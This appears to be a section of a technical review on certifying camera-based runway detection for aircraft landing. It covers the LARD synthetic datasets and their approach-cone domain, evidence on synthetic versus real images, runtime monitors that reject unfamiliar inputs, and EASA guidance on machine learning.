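The single-runway rule exists because a detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use. It excludes many approaches. If two parallel runways are 200 metres apart, an aircraft lined up with one is also inside the other's cone until it is about 1.5 nautical miles away, so the rule excludes the first half of the approach.

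The visibility rule conflicts with the cone as written. At 0.08 nautical miles (148 metres) from the aiming point, the aircraft has already passed the threshold, so a forward-facing camera cannot see the whole runway. This is a good argument for writing the domain in numbers, since a reviewer could find the mistake with a subtraction.

A fourth restriction, to clear daylight without clouds or precipitation, came later, when the researchers chose a tool to generate the images.

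### The set of all landing images

The detector's first ODD was "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing" on a very large set of runways. Cappi and colleagues called it unexploitable but included it as a step towards a better one.

The definition is correct, but engineers cannot use it as a specification. It gives no ranges to sample from, no proportions to match, and no conditions to check a dataset for. It also defines an infinite set, of which any finite dataset is a negligible part, so engineers could not measure any gain in coverage if a dataset grew from 10,000 images to 10 million.

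To make the domain usable, Cappi and colleagues propose that engineers project the landing geometry onto the image, ask experts which visible features matter, and write data quality requirements.

### Projecting the runway onto the image

The projection has two steps. The extrinsic matrix, which contains the camera's position and rotation, converts the coordinates of a runway corner into distances from the camera: *X* to the right, *Y* downwards and *Z* ahead. The intrinsic matrix, which contains the focal length *f* in pixels and the image centre (*u*₀, *v*₀), converts these distances into a pixel position:

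*u* = *u*₀ + *f X* / *Z*

*v* = *v*₀ + *f Y* / *Z*

An object of width *W* facing the camera at distance *Z* appears *f W* / *Z* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 2,000 pixels and the runway is 45 metres wide. At 3 nautical miles, or 5,556 metres, the runway appears 2,000 × 45 / 5,556, or about 16, pixels wide. At 0.08 nautical miles, it appears about 600 pixels wide, measured at the aiming point. The detector has to recognise the same object at sizes that differ by a factor of nearly 40.

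The formula also gives the runway's shape. One example is a 3-kilometre runway seen from 3 nautical miles on a 3° descent, by a level camera pointing parallel to it. From the centreline, the runway fits in a box about 17 pixels wide and 40 tall, and fills about 82% of it. From 4° to one side, the runway looks slanted, so the box widens to about 68 pixels and the runway fills only 21% of it.

The runway's position in the image depends more on the direction the aircraft's nose points than on the aircraft's location. A yaw of 10° shifts the runway sideways by about 350 pixels, while flying 4° off the centreline shifts the aiming point by only 140 pixels.

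Engineers can use such calculations to set limits on the size, shape and position of the runway in the image. But the limits apply only to one camera, since halving the focal length halves every size in the image.

### What experts look for

Geometry gives the runway's outline but not its appearance or surroundings. To describe these, Cappi and colleagues ask experts to name the visible features, or concepts, that people use to recognise a runway, and sort them into four groups.

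A runway must have every **primary concept**, including the four-sided shape, a clear boundary with the ground outside, and the main markings. **Secondary concepts**, such as a control tower, parked aircraft or parallel taxiways, support the identification but may be absent. **Tertiary concepts**, such as the colour of the vegetation or nearby mountains, should not affect the identification. **Quaternary concepts** indicate that the object is something else. For example, cars, road signs and a central divider would show that a supposed runway is a motorway.

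The groups are also useful after training. Engineers can use explainability methods to estimate which concepts a model relied on for its output, then look those concepts up in the lists. Tyre marks, one of the paper's examples, help people spot a runway, but not every runway has them, so the model must also work without them. If the model relies on a tertiary concept such as green fields, engineers should change the training data or retrain the model. They can compile the quaternary list from the model's false alarms.

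The researchers recognise that a strict definition of primary concepts fails at long range. The stripes of the piano are about 1.8 metres wide. With the camera above, each stripe is less than one pixel wide at 3 nautical miles, and reaches two pixels only about 1.8 kilometres from the threshold. The image therefore lacks a visible piano for most of the approach, although its absence is supposed to mean that the object is not a runway. Each distance band would need its own list of primary concepts.

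None of the paper's dataset checks counts how many images contain tyre marks, a control tower or a nearby motorway, although such counts would show whether the model could have learned a shortcut.

### A million cells

Even without visual features, the six parameters of the cone are difficult to cover. Dividing each range into ten intervals gives a million combinations for one runway in one kind of weather. These intervals are still fairly coarse, at 2° for yaw and about 540 metres for distance.

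Ducoffe and colleagues generated 14,433 synthetic training images of 32 runways at 16 airports. Even if every image were in a different cell, they would occupy only 1.4% of the million cells. Each runway has 451 images on average, which could occupy at most 0.05% of the cells for that runway. The synthetic test set has 2,221 images of 79 runways at 40 other airports, or about 28 per runway.

The dataset uses a few hundred training images per runway as a compromise. Many images would look nearly the same if there were thousands per runway, and the model might memorise the runways. With only a few dozen, the dataset would contain few extreme positions, and annotators would have to locate the corners of many more runways.

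However, some cells don't need their own images. Yaw, pitch and roll only turn the camera, and engineers can reproduce a turn almost exactly by warping an existing image, except for what enters at the edges. That leaves three position parameters and 1,000 cells per runway, which 451 images could cover much better. Cappi and colleagues recommend looking for dependencies between parameters to reduce the size of an ODD, and using this one would be effective.

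The sampling method makes coverage worse near the limits. Ducoffe and colleagues generated approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the middle of each range, so most images are from positions near the centre of the cone. A landing system is most likely to need help on approaches in the highest tenth of the range for both path angles. If the limits lie two standard deviations from the centre, only about 15 of the 14,433 training images would cover these approaches, compared with 144 under uniform sampling.

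### Checking the dataset

Cappi and colleagues take four data quality requirements from the draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, and check LARD against each.

| Requirement | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | Choice of Google Earth Studio to generate images | High-quality images, but no bad weather or realistic night |
| Completeness | Plots of aircraft positions and a map of airports | Training positions span the cone, and surroundings vary |
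| Representativeness | Position and shape of the runway in the image, and distance to it | Similar in the training and test sets, with few large runways |
| Accuracy | Method of producing corner labels | Automatic projection satisfies the requirement |

The paper's requirements are much less precise than the 2020 check on the sun's elevation, which specified a share of images for each band and a tolerance. Completeness requires "guarantees" about coverage and representativeness requires extensive testing, but neither has a threshold. An assessor could therefore accept or reject the same plots without contradicting either requirement.

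#### Source suitability

Google Earth Studio renders views from satellite imagery along a user-defined path, but it could not simulate adverse weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues did not consider these limits critical. They restricted the ODD to clear daylight because of the tool's limits, not because of an operational need.

Ducoffe and colleagues give some operational reason to start with good weather: most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather, often because of human error. But that does not explain why the dataset excludes clear nights. In certification, engineers should first decide whether the aircraft needs to land at night, and then either find a generator that can produce night images or accept that the function will be unavailable at night. Ducoffe and colleagues do tell engineers to report such restrictions to the system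 designers for negotiation.

The more basic question is whether synthetic images can substitute for photographs. Cappi and colleagues show a photograph beside synthetic versions of the same scene and find the surroundings very similar. They acknowledge that the substitution needs a rationale and a verification activity, but leave both to future work. Without them, the other three checks can show only that the dataset is suitable for runways as they appear in Google Earth.

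#### Completeness

The completeness check consists of looking at plots. The training images span the cone in three dimensions, and the smaller test set also covers a variety of positions. However, the plots show only position, so images with unusual combinations of yaw, pitch and roll could be missing. A three-dimensional plot of 14,433 points can look full even when most cells of the six-dimensional space are empty.

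The map shows airports around the world in varied surroundings, including snow, cities, water and mountains. But the paper sets no minimum for any type of terrain, and with only 16 training airports, some types may appear at just one or two.

#### Representativeness

Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set represents the ODD, then compare the training set with the test set. They find that most boxes are 0.5 to 1.5 times as tall as they are wide, and that most runways fill 20% to 80% of their box. Both sets have few images in which the runway appears large, and they warn that this may bias the model when the aircraft is close to landing.

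The requirement calls for a specified distribution, but the cone gives only a range for each parameter, so the assumption takes the distribution's place. The same generator produced both synthetic sets from the same cone, so they would look alike even if neither resembled real approaches. For instance, the range of 20–80% is close to the 21% and 82% in the worked example above, so it may reflect little beyond the geometry that the engineers entered.

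Recorded traffic would make a better reference. Cappi and colleagues suggest building operational scenarios from it and from manoeuvres such as flying at an angle to the runway in a crosswind. Engineers could use such records to specify how often aircraft in service occupy each part of the cone.

The comparison with photographs is weaker still because the video frames have no recorded aircraft positions. The researchers compare time to landing in the videos with distance to the runway in the synthetic images. They also find that runways in the videos tend to appear towards the bottom right, probably because of where the cameras were in the cockpits. Ducoffe and colleagues consider the real images to be inside the cone "by definition" because they came from commercial aircraft, but this is an assumption about how airliners fly that nobody can verify from the recorded data.

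#### Corner labels

Both papers define a runway by the pixel positions of its four corners. Annotators can mark corners in any image, including a video frame from an unknown camera, and engineers can easily convert them into a bounding box or an outline. For synthetic images, annotators record the corners' geographical coordinates once, and the generator projects them onto every image.

The method is less precise at long range. With the camera above, a runway 16 pixels wide is 5,625 metres away and one 15 pixels wide is 6,000 metres away, so a one-pixel error changes a distance based on width alone by 375 metres. Using all four corners helps, but the calculation remains sensitive to small errors. It can also fail when something hides a corner, which happens in cockpit videos but in none of the synthetic images.

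Cappi and colleagues conclude that automatic projection "directly satisfies" the accuracy requirement. But projection only preserves the accuracy of the coordinates, so if a runway corner is 3 metres off in the database, it is wrong in every image of that runway labelled by projection. The argument also does not apply to the real images, in which people marked the runway corners by hand.

### A second dataset

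Most of the same institutions, together with Thales, released a new version in 2026. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that sampling from the original cone produced unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how models would perform in service. They also call the focus on single-runway airports a significant limitation, since airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

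The new dataset has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, made with five generators: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. For each of nearly 980 runways, the researchers drew ten random poses in each of three distance segments, then rendered the same poses in every generator. The dataset therefore has at most about 29,000 different poses, enough to fill at most 3% of the million cells. It covers many more runways than the first version, but with only about 30 poses for each.

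The new cone, which Bougacha and colleagues describe as tighter, is narrower mainly in its lateral angle, down from ±4° to ±3°. The vertical range more than doubles, to between −1.8° and −5.2°, and the pitch range grows from 8° to 20°. In the farthest segment, yaw can reach 24° and roll 30° in either direction. Because the program draws each value uniformly within its range, it can still combine extremes that a pilot would rarely if ever fly together. The new cone ends 280 metres before the threshold, which removes the earlier conflict with full visibility.

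The researchers also had to correct the corner labels. Positions in the public airport database they started from were often several metres off, and the same coordinates could appear in different places in different generators. For each generator, they placed a virtual camera directly above every threshold and discarded unusable views by hand. A model trained on 500 labelled images then found the ends of the painted stripes, and the program converted their pixel positions back into coordinates. Bougacha and colleagues warn that an error of a few metres at a corner makes a label unusable, so label accuracy depends on this calibration at least as much as on the projection.

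Quality control may have made the dataset easier than real conditions. The researchers dropped 40 of the 300 busiest airports because of poor satellite images, and later discarded roughly a quarter of the planned images. Some of these showed impossible situations, such as an aircraft inside a hill, but others had missing or badly degraded runway markings. Real markings also wear out, so a model may need to handle some of the conditions the researchers removed.

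Bougacha and colleagues also kept the clear-weather restriction so that they could compare the five generators, some of which cannot produce night or bad-weather images. Cappi and colleagues had declared the restriction obsolete once they added Flight Simulator.

### Results at unseen airports

Models trained on LARD score well on average precision, the usual measure, but it may not reflect what the landing system needs. Average precision combines missed runways and false alarms into a score from 0 to 100, and counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors on images from LARD's first version, mostly synthetic and mostly of airports outside the training set. The detectors scored 96.88 and 98.13.

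However, the next stage needs all four corners, so the box has to contain the whole runway. When Zouzou and colleagues counted only boxes that did, the scores fell to 0.77 and 1.31. So large a drop is not very surprising, because if each side of a box is equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the runway's edge, all four sides fall outside only once in 16 times.

The researchers then enlarged the boxes using conformal prediction, which calculates a margin from the errors on a separate set of images. The margin should be large enough in a chosen share of cases, here 70%. It averaged between 7 and 12 pixels per side, and the stricter scores rose to between 52.71 and 56.86. The enlarged boxes contained the runway 74–77% of the time. A landing system would need a far higher share and therefore larger boxes. The guarantee also applies only if the images in service follow the same distribution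 as those used to set the margin.

The second version of LARD allows a stricter test of detectors at new airports, because Bougacha and colleagues put about half the airports in the training set and the rest in the test set. A detector trained on runways inside the ODD scored 0.967 out of 1 when a predicted box had to overlap the labelled one by 50% to count as correct, and 0.812 when it had to overlap by 75%. So the detector usually found the runway at an unfamiliar airport but was less reliable at locating its edges.

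The researchers also labelled runways just outside the ODD, where at least one parameter exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. The detector was not trained to find these runways, yet it found 4,632 of the 8,178 in the test set. A second detector, trained on them as well, found 7,808, but average precision inside the ODD fell from 0.697 to 0.627 because the extra detections counted as false alarms. Leaving out-of-domain runways unlabelled during training evidently does not train a detector to ignore them, so a confident detection is poor evidence that the aircraft is inside the approach cone.

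Some models' performance dropped more when the image generator changed than when the airport changed. A model trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on those from the other four sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. All the test images were synthetic, so these results do not measure performance on photographs.

### From synthetic images to photographs

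The best direct evidence comes from another dataset. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used private photographs taken from an aircraft approaching US airports. They trained a detector on 1,000 real images from 19 airports, on 10,000 synthetic X-Plane images from 199 airports, or on both, and tested it on 200 daytime photographs from eight unseen airports. They repeated the experiment with 5,000 of the synthetic images set at night and added a test on 200 night photographs from the same eight airports.

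| Training images | Day score, no night images in training | Day score, night images in synthetic training set | Night score, night images in synthetic training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.60 | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic only | 59.04 | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both | 65.25 | 66.77 | 43.38 |

The real training images were all taken in daytime, so the "real only" model is the same throughout. The scores are average precision over several overlap thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

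In daylight, the detector did about as well when trained on synthetic images alone as on real ones alone. The difference was 0.44 points on 200 test images, which is too small to mean much. This doesn't show that the two kinds of image are equivalent, because the synthetic set had ten times as many images and airports, and the detector had already learned from ordinary photographs in both cases. The gain of more than six points from combining the two sets is more informative, because it suggests that each contains something the other lacks.

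The detector trained on real daytime images lost almost three quarters of its score at night, which shows how much a daylight restriction can matter. Adding synthetic night images to the training data recovered much of the loss. Chigot and colleagues had no real night images for training, so they could not measure how much better those would have worked. Their best night score, 43.75, came from adding a method that encourages the model to represent real and synthetic runways similarly. The same model scored 67.50 on daytime images.

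These results do not fully agree with those from LARD 2.0, where X-Plane was the worst single source. Chigot and colleagues also used X-Plane, and their synthetic-only model matched the one trained on photographs. The studies used different detectors, image settings and numbers of images, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Still, engineers should be careful about training a model on one generator's images, testing it on another's, and using the result to predict how well it will perform on photographs.

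In October 2026 the evidence for LARD's own images was still limited. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates the assessment of synthetic against real images as only "partial" for both versions of LARD, because neither includes a quantitative measure of credibility for each stage of the approach. It argues that realistic rendering does not make an error model developed in simulation valid for real images. The paper presents a competing simulator and gives it full marks, but its criticism is consistent with what Cappi and colleagues had left undone.

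Zhu and colleagues propose a score that compares real and simulated scenes using a neural network's features. They do not present the score as a certified safety threshold, and they note that a model's accuracy on its task is more direct evidence than a small distance between two sets of images.

In the first version of LARD, Ducoffe and colleagues set aside five runways that appear in both the synthetic training images and the photographs, so that engineers could examine the effect of rendering without also changing the airport. The original paper had only 103 photographs in total, although Chigot and colleagues put the number at 1,800 by 2025. If a detector made no errors on 103 independent photographs, the DEEL formula would still give an upper bound of about 6% on its true error rate. A direct comparison would require many more photographs with a known camera and aircraft position, so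 that engineers could render each view and measure the detector's error on both the photograph and the rendering.

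## Recognizing and handling inputs outside the domain, 2021–2026

A landing system designed for clear daylight needs a way to detect nightfall, and engineers use a runtime monitor for this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Thales, ONERA and several laboratories in Toulouse, classifies such monitors by the problem each one addresses.

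The system can leave its ODD, for example when the aircraft is 6° off the runway's centreline and the limit is 4°. An input can also differ statistically from the training data while the aircraft stays inside the ODD, for example when red desert surrounds the runway but appeared in none of the training images. Finally, the model can be wrong about an ordinary image, such as by drawing its box around a taxiway on a clear day.

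These events overlap only partly. A picture taken 6° off the centreline may look like many in the training set, and the model may detect the runway in it correctly.

Researchers often use "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" for any test of whether an input is unfamiliar, including tests that use the model's internal values. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for tests on the input alone. They call tests on internal values or outputs *out-of-model-scope* monitoring, because an odd internal value could come from an odd image or from an error in how the model processes a normal one.

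### Checking measured conditions

The simplest monitor compares a sensor reading with a limit. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that DLR flew on a drone standing in for an air taxi. A learned detector searches the camera image for people on the landing pad, and the aircraft has to abort the landing if the detector finds any. The researchers used puppets in place of people.

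| Parameter | Whole aircraft | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° |

The detector's limits are tighter because people look smaller from higher up, speed blurs the image, and tilting the camera changes a person's outline. The engineers set these limits from the available training data and their own judgement. They also kept the drone inside geofences over an airfield, where the background is uniform.

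The lower altitude limit leaves the last 20 metres of the descent uncovered. An air taxi could check the pad from 20 metres, but if someone walked onto the pad during the descent, the detector would already be outside its ODD. The aircraft would need another sensor for those 20 metres, or a detector trained on images from lower down.

Torens and colleagues take the flights as evidence that ODD monitoring can support performance and safety. This is a reasonable claim for a demonstration, but tests with one drone over one airfield can't establish how often such a monitor would fail in service.

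The advantage of such checks is that engineers can write them as rules and verify them conventionally. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) generated monitors from written specifications for electric aircraft made by the German company Volocopter. They point out that the monitor's developers must also follow strict aeronautical standards, because the aircraft's safety depends on the monitor.

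Rules work only for conditions the system can measure. Engineers can calculate some properties of a camera image from its pixels, as Confiance.ai did for a model that inspects welds at a Renault plant. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Monitoring of AI Models*, monitored brightness and blur, which a study with Renault had identified as the two parameters that most affected the model. They altered images to find the limits beyond which the model's score fell sharply.

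LNE, a French testing and certification laboratory, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor raised an alarm for 90–100% of the images with medium or heavy disturbance, but it still raised too many false alarms. LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was disturbed, whether or not the model had misjudged the weld. The test therefore measured how well the monitor detected disturbed images, which is easier than detecting the model's errors.

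### Why a perfect detector of unfamiliar images is not enough

In 2022, much research on monitors was limited because it scored them on whether they could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues asked in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) how many of a model's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch.

They could simulate one because they knew where every image came from. They paired each of three public image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three showed new kinds of object, three had changes such as blur or altered brightness, and three contained deliberate attacks on the model. Using two networks with each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

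With new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the scenarios. The missed errors were all on familiar images. The detector did worse with altered images and attacks, and it also rejected many altered images that the model had classified correctly.

The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar images misses depends heavily on how common those images are. One of the networks was wrong on 6.3% of its ordinary test images. If half of all images showed new objects, on which the network is always wrong, a perfect detector would catch 94% of the errors. If only one image in 1,000 did, it would catch less than 2%, because nearly all the errors would be on familiar images. A camera in service is probably closer to the second case.

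There is no clear point at which an image becomes unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened images by a factor of two, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would mostly reject correct answers. They recommend judging monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, not by whether they detect unfamiliar images. They also found that monitors work slightly better if developers first remove the training images that the model gets wrong, since otherwise the monitor learns to treat those images as safe.

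### Three monitors on runway images

Four years later, Dario and colleagues applied this advice to runway detection. They began by checking the training images from the first version of LARD against the landing approach cone. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) were inside it. They discarded the others, trained a small detector on 22 of the remaining runways, and used five more for validation.

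They then gave the detector three monitors:

- The **ODD monitor** checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the six ranges of the cone. In the experiment these values came from the dataset, but in flight they would come from GPS and inertial sensors.
- The **OOD monitor** calculates the image's brightness, saturation, complexity and amount of edges, a method taken from the DLR work. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
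- The **model monitor** reads values from the detector's last internal layer. During development, the researchers drew boxes in the space of these values around groups of correct detections. In service, a detection outside all the boxes is suspect.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

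| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together rejected about half of the errors, and that their combined gain was nearly the sum of their individual gains. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error, not much less than the 9.7 that the monitors removed. The error rate was 20.2% across all images and still 17.7% among those the monitors accepted.

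Almost all of that improvement came from the model monitor. The ODD and OOD monitors did so little better than random rejection that the difference could be chance. Images outside the cone were barely harder for the detector than those inside it, which agrees with the LARD 2.0 finding that a detector often locates runways beyond its specified limits. An ODD check is still worthwhile because the applicant has no evidence about the error rate outside the ODD, but it shouldn't count as a way of catching the model's mistakes.

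In a second experiment, the researchers added fog, noise, excess brightness and two kinds of blur to the images, each at three strengths. They left the recorded positions unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. The OOD monitor did much better here. In the heaviest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images, and errors that the monitor failed to reject made up only 1.2% of images. The monitor also rejected nearly all the correct outputs, which isn't really a fault because the ODD excludes fog. It was in effect enforcing a limit that the ODD monitor could not check, since the position data did not include weather.

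The OOD monitor's success depended on the type of disturbance. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of these errors. The blur evidently caused detection errors without making the four image properties extreme.

Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

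### When problems are rare

Even a far better monitor produces mostly false alarms if out-of-domain frames are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is outside the domain, and a monitor catches 95% of these frames but raises an alarm on 1% of the others. In a million frames, the monitor catches 950 of the 1,000 outside the domain and misses 50. It raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are true.

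An approach from 3 nautical miles at 140 knots takes about 77 seconds. At ten frames a second, the crew would get about eight false alarms on each approach. For even half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.1%.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, requiring five consecutive alarms would nearly eliminate false ones and still catch 77% of five-frame runs outside the domain. But neighbouring frames look alike, so an unusual field beside the runway might trigger the monitor throughout an approach. Such clustering could be better for the airline, because if the 1% of frames that trigger false alarms all came from one approach in 100, the other 99 would have none.

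Kaakai and Raffi use time more systematically. Their design checks the present moment, checks the recent past for faults such as an oscillating output, and extrapolates the trend to predict problems. They argue that a well-designed system has no single point of failure, so one wrong output cannot cause an accident and persistent errors matter more. In 2023 they had results only for the check on the present moment.

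### Responding to a rejected input

A monitor's alarm also needs to trigger a useful response. In their tables of data categories, Kaakai and colleagues suggest responses for each kind of input, and most of these are variations on four responses.

| Response | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Block the input or replace it with a substitute value | The system must first recognise the bad input |
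| Switching | Send the input to another function, such as conventional software | The other function must work in the same conditions |
| Output limits | Reject or replace an output outside its permitted range | A wrong output can be within the range |
| Cross-checking | Compare inputs from dissimilar, independent sources | A disagreement doesn't identify the wrong source |

The ML constituent handles inputs that are outside its model's ODD but inside its own. If an input is outside the constituent's ODD too, the larger subsystem has to keep it from reaching the constituent. Kaakai and colleagues also want developers to study outliers found in service, because some of them may belong in the ODD.

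Output limits are more useful if they depend on the situation. With the camera in the earlier example, a 45-metre runway looks about 16 pixels wide from 3 nautical miles. A box 200 pixels wide might be fine near the threshold, but from 3 nautical miles the detector must have found something else. A GPS position accurate to a few hundred metres would be enough to catch the mistake.

Aviation already had a standard practice, ASTM F3269-21, in which a safety monitor supervises the output of a complex function and switches to a recovery function when the output crosses a set threshold. Torens and colleagues extended the monitoring to the function's inputs, which they found earlier work had seldom discussed.

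Staying within the domain is better still. Gyllenhammar and colleagues argue in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* that the safety case for a self-driving vehicle has to show that the vehicle will not leave its ODD. They present four generic strategies for this, and use cases are a convenient way to apply a strategy to a whole group of operating conditions. An airline, for example, could check some conditions before departure, such as whether the runway has the required markings and whether the aircraft will arrive in daylight. It could check the weather again before the descent. Alignment with the runway can change within seconds, so it needs monitoring during the approach.

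### The cost of a fallback late in a landing

If a train's system rejects an image of a signal, the train can usually brake, which causes a delay but is fairly safe. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, and its options get worse as it descends.

At 3 nautical miles on a 3° approach, the aircraft is about 290 metres above the runway, and the pilot has more than a minute to take over or begin a go-around (abandon the landing and climb away). At 0.08 nautical miles, where the original approach cone ends, the aircraft is about 8 metres up and two seconds from the aiming point. A pilot who wasn't already watching the runway could hardly take over in that time, and the wheels might touch the ground before a go-around took effect. Waiting for five consecutive alarms would take half a second, during which the aircraft would travel about 36 metres.

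If 8.7% of alarms are true, and every true alarm means a wrong output, a fallback is worthwhile only if using a wrong output would be more than about 11 times as harmful as the fallback. This is probably true at 3 nautical miles, where a needless go-around mostly wastes fuel and time, but it is much less certain just above the runway. A sensible design might therefore raise the alarm threshold as the aircraft descends, or rely briefly on inertial sensors and the last accepted position.

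*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes learning a monitor that could give earlier warning by predicting from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to exit its ODD.

The quality of the fallback matters as much as that of the monitor. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) studied drones that must land in populated areas after a failure. The default response is to open a parachute, which gives no control over where the drone lands. The alternative in the paper uses onboard sensors to find a safe area, with a monitor on the learned component, and appeared to be much safer than the parachute.

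### Can a monitor detect what nobody named?

Novelty data satisfy the written ODD only because engineers left out a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues claim that monitors may be unable to detect such data, which is too pessimistic for a condition like air temperature that aircraft already measure. The claim is stronger if it is limited to rule-based monitoring, since nobody can write a limit for a condition they haven't thought of.

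An OOD detector can flag conditions that engineers never listed. For example, if a new crop turned the fields around an airport purple, the image could be unusual enough to trigger an alarm. The detector in the runway experiment had no rule for noise, but it rejected nearly every noisy image.

The evidence for monitors that use learned features is weaker. They seem more promising in principle because they can respond to content as well as to properties such as brightness. But on the altered runway images, the model monitor caught only between 6% and 34% of the detector's errors, depending on the disturbance. The lowest rate came with the heaviest noise, where the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model it supervises, so whatever disturbs the model can disturb the monitor too. They tested only one simple method, and a better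 one might catch more errors.

Any detector that uses only the image would miss some novel conditions, because two images can look the same even when the conditions behind them differ. A detector will also accept a condition that the domain definition doesn't name if the training data already contain it. For example, if a tenth of the training images were taken through a dirty lens and nobody noticed, the detector would treat a dirty lens as normal.

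Kaakai and colleagues suggest output limits as a partial remedy, because novelty data may produce an output outside its permitted range. But these limits would probably miss the error in their take-off example, where the model's mistaken response would be appropriate at Mach 0.225 and so is well within the normal range.

Adding a learned detector creates more certification work. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method partly because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and even ODD. They suggest using their affinity score as a monitor because it falls gradually, so the system could warn the crew before the score reached the limit. But the score cannot reflect a condition that is missing from the recordings.

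OOD detectors can therefore detect unnamed conditions, but not reliably. It seems sensible for engineers to look for missing parameters by examining the rejected images after each flight, but not to claim in a safety case that a detector will catch unnamed conditions.

### Can a learned component know its context?

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object more generally that an ODD written in human terms can give false confidence, because the conditions in which the model works may be quite different. People who design and operate a conventional system understand its surroundings in roughly the same way, so an operator can notice when conditions are wrong. A learned component processes arrays of numbers and has no such understanding. The paper's examples include a detector that labelled street art as a bus, and the automated car that killed a pedestrian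 in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 after repeatedly changing its classification of her.

The runway experiment gives this some support. The heaviest sensor noise raised the detector's error rate from 20.2% to 81.6%, while the heaviest fog raised it only to 29.3%, even though few people would list noise as a hazard before fog.

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers examine the trained model to find its real domain, then design safeguards for the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Engineers would have to translate the model's internal representation into conditions that a safety analyst can use, and might have to repeat the work after each retraining.

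The best answer to the objection is that the component doesn't need to detect its context if the system around it can. A clock can establish that it is night, GPS can establish that the aircraft is off course, and a database can establish that the runway lacks the required markings. None of these checks depends on how the model processes the image. Similarly, one of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that the monitor should not share a failure mode with the function it monitors.

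This answer works for conditions that an independent source can measure. It also adds dependencies. A camera system that needs GPS to confirm that it is within its domain becomes unavailable when GPS fails. The objection still holds for glare, worn markings or an unfamiliar object beside the runway, where the image may be the only source of information.

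## European aviation rules on domains and data, 2021 to December 2026

EASA has put most of the French engineers' ideas into its guidance on machine learning. Applicants have to define the ODD, derive data requirements from it, and monitor the system in service. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 but had not adopted them by September 2026. The industry standard that should supply much of the detail was still in preparation in June 2026.

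### EASA's concept papers

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human involvement. EASA's first concept paper covered Level 1 in December 2021, and Issue 2 added Level 2 in March 2024. A camera system that marks the runway on the pilot's display would probably be Level 1, and one that steers the aircraft towards the runway under the pilot's supervision would be Level 2.

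EASA's concept papers are not regulations. In Issue 2, EASA describes its objectives as a first usable set, not as definitive or detailed guidance. It wants applicants to know early what it is likely to expect. EASA can still apply the material to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which it and the applicant settle how to handle an unusual certification question.

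The French work directly influenced Issue 2, which refers applicants to the DEEL workgroup's 2021 white paper for sampling methods and for good practice on data requirements. Issue 2 also calls for applicants to identify edge cases, corner cases, outliers, inliers and novelties, the same categories that Kaakai and colleagues had defined a year earlier.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They refine the requirements down the left side, build the product at the bottom, and verify it against the requirements up the right side. EASA's process for learned components is W-shaped because developers verify the model twice, once after training it and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. They repeat the check because the conversion can change the model's outputs, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits.

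| Stage | What the applicant has to do |
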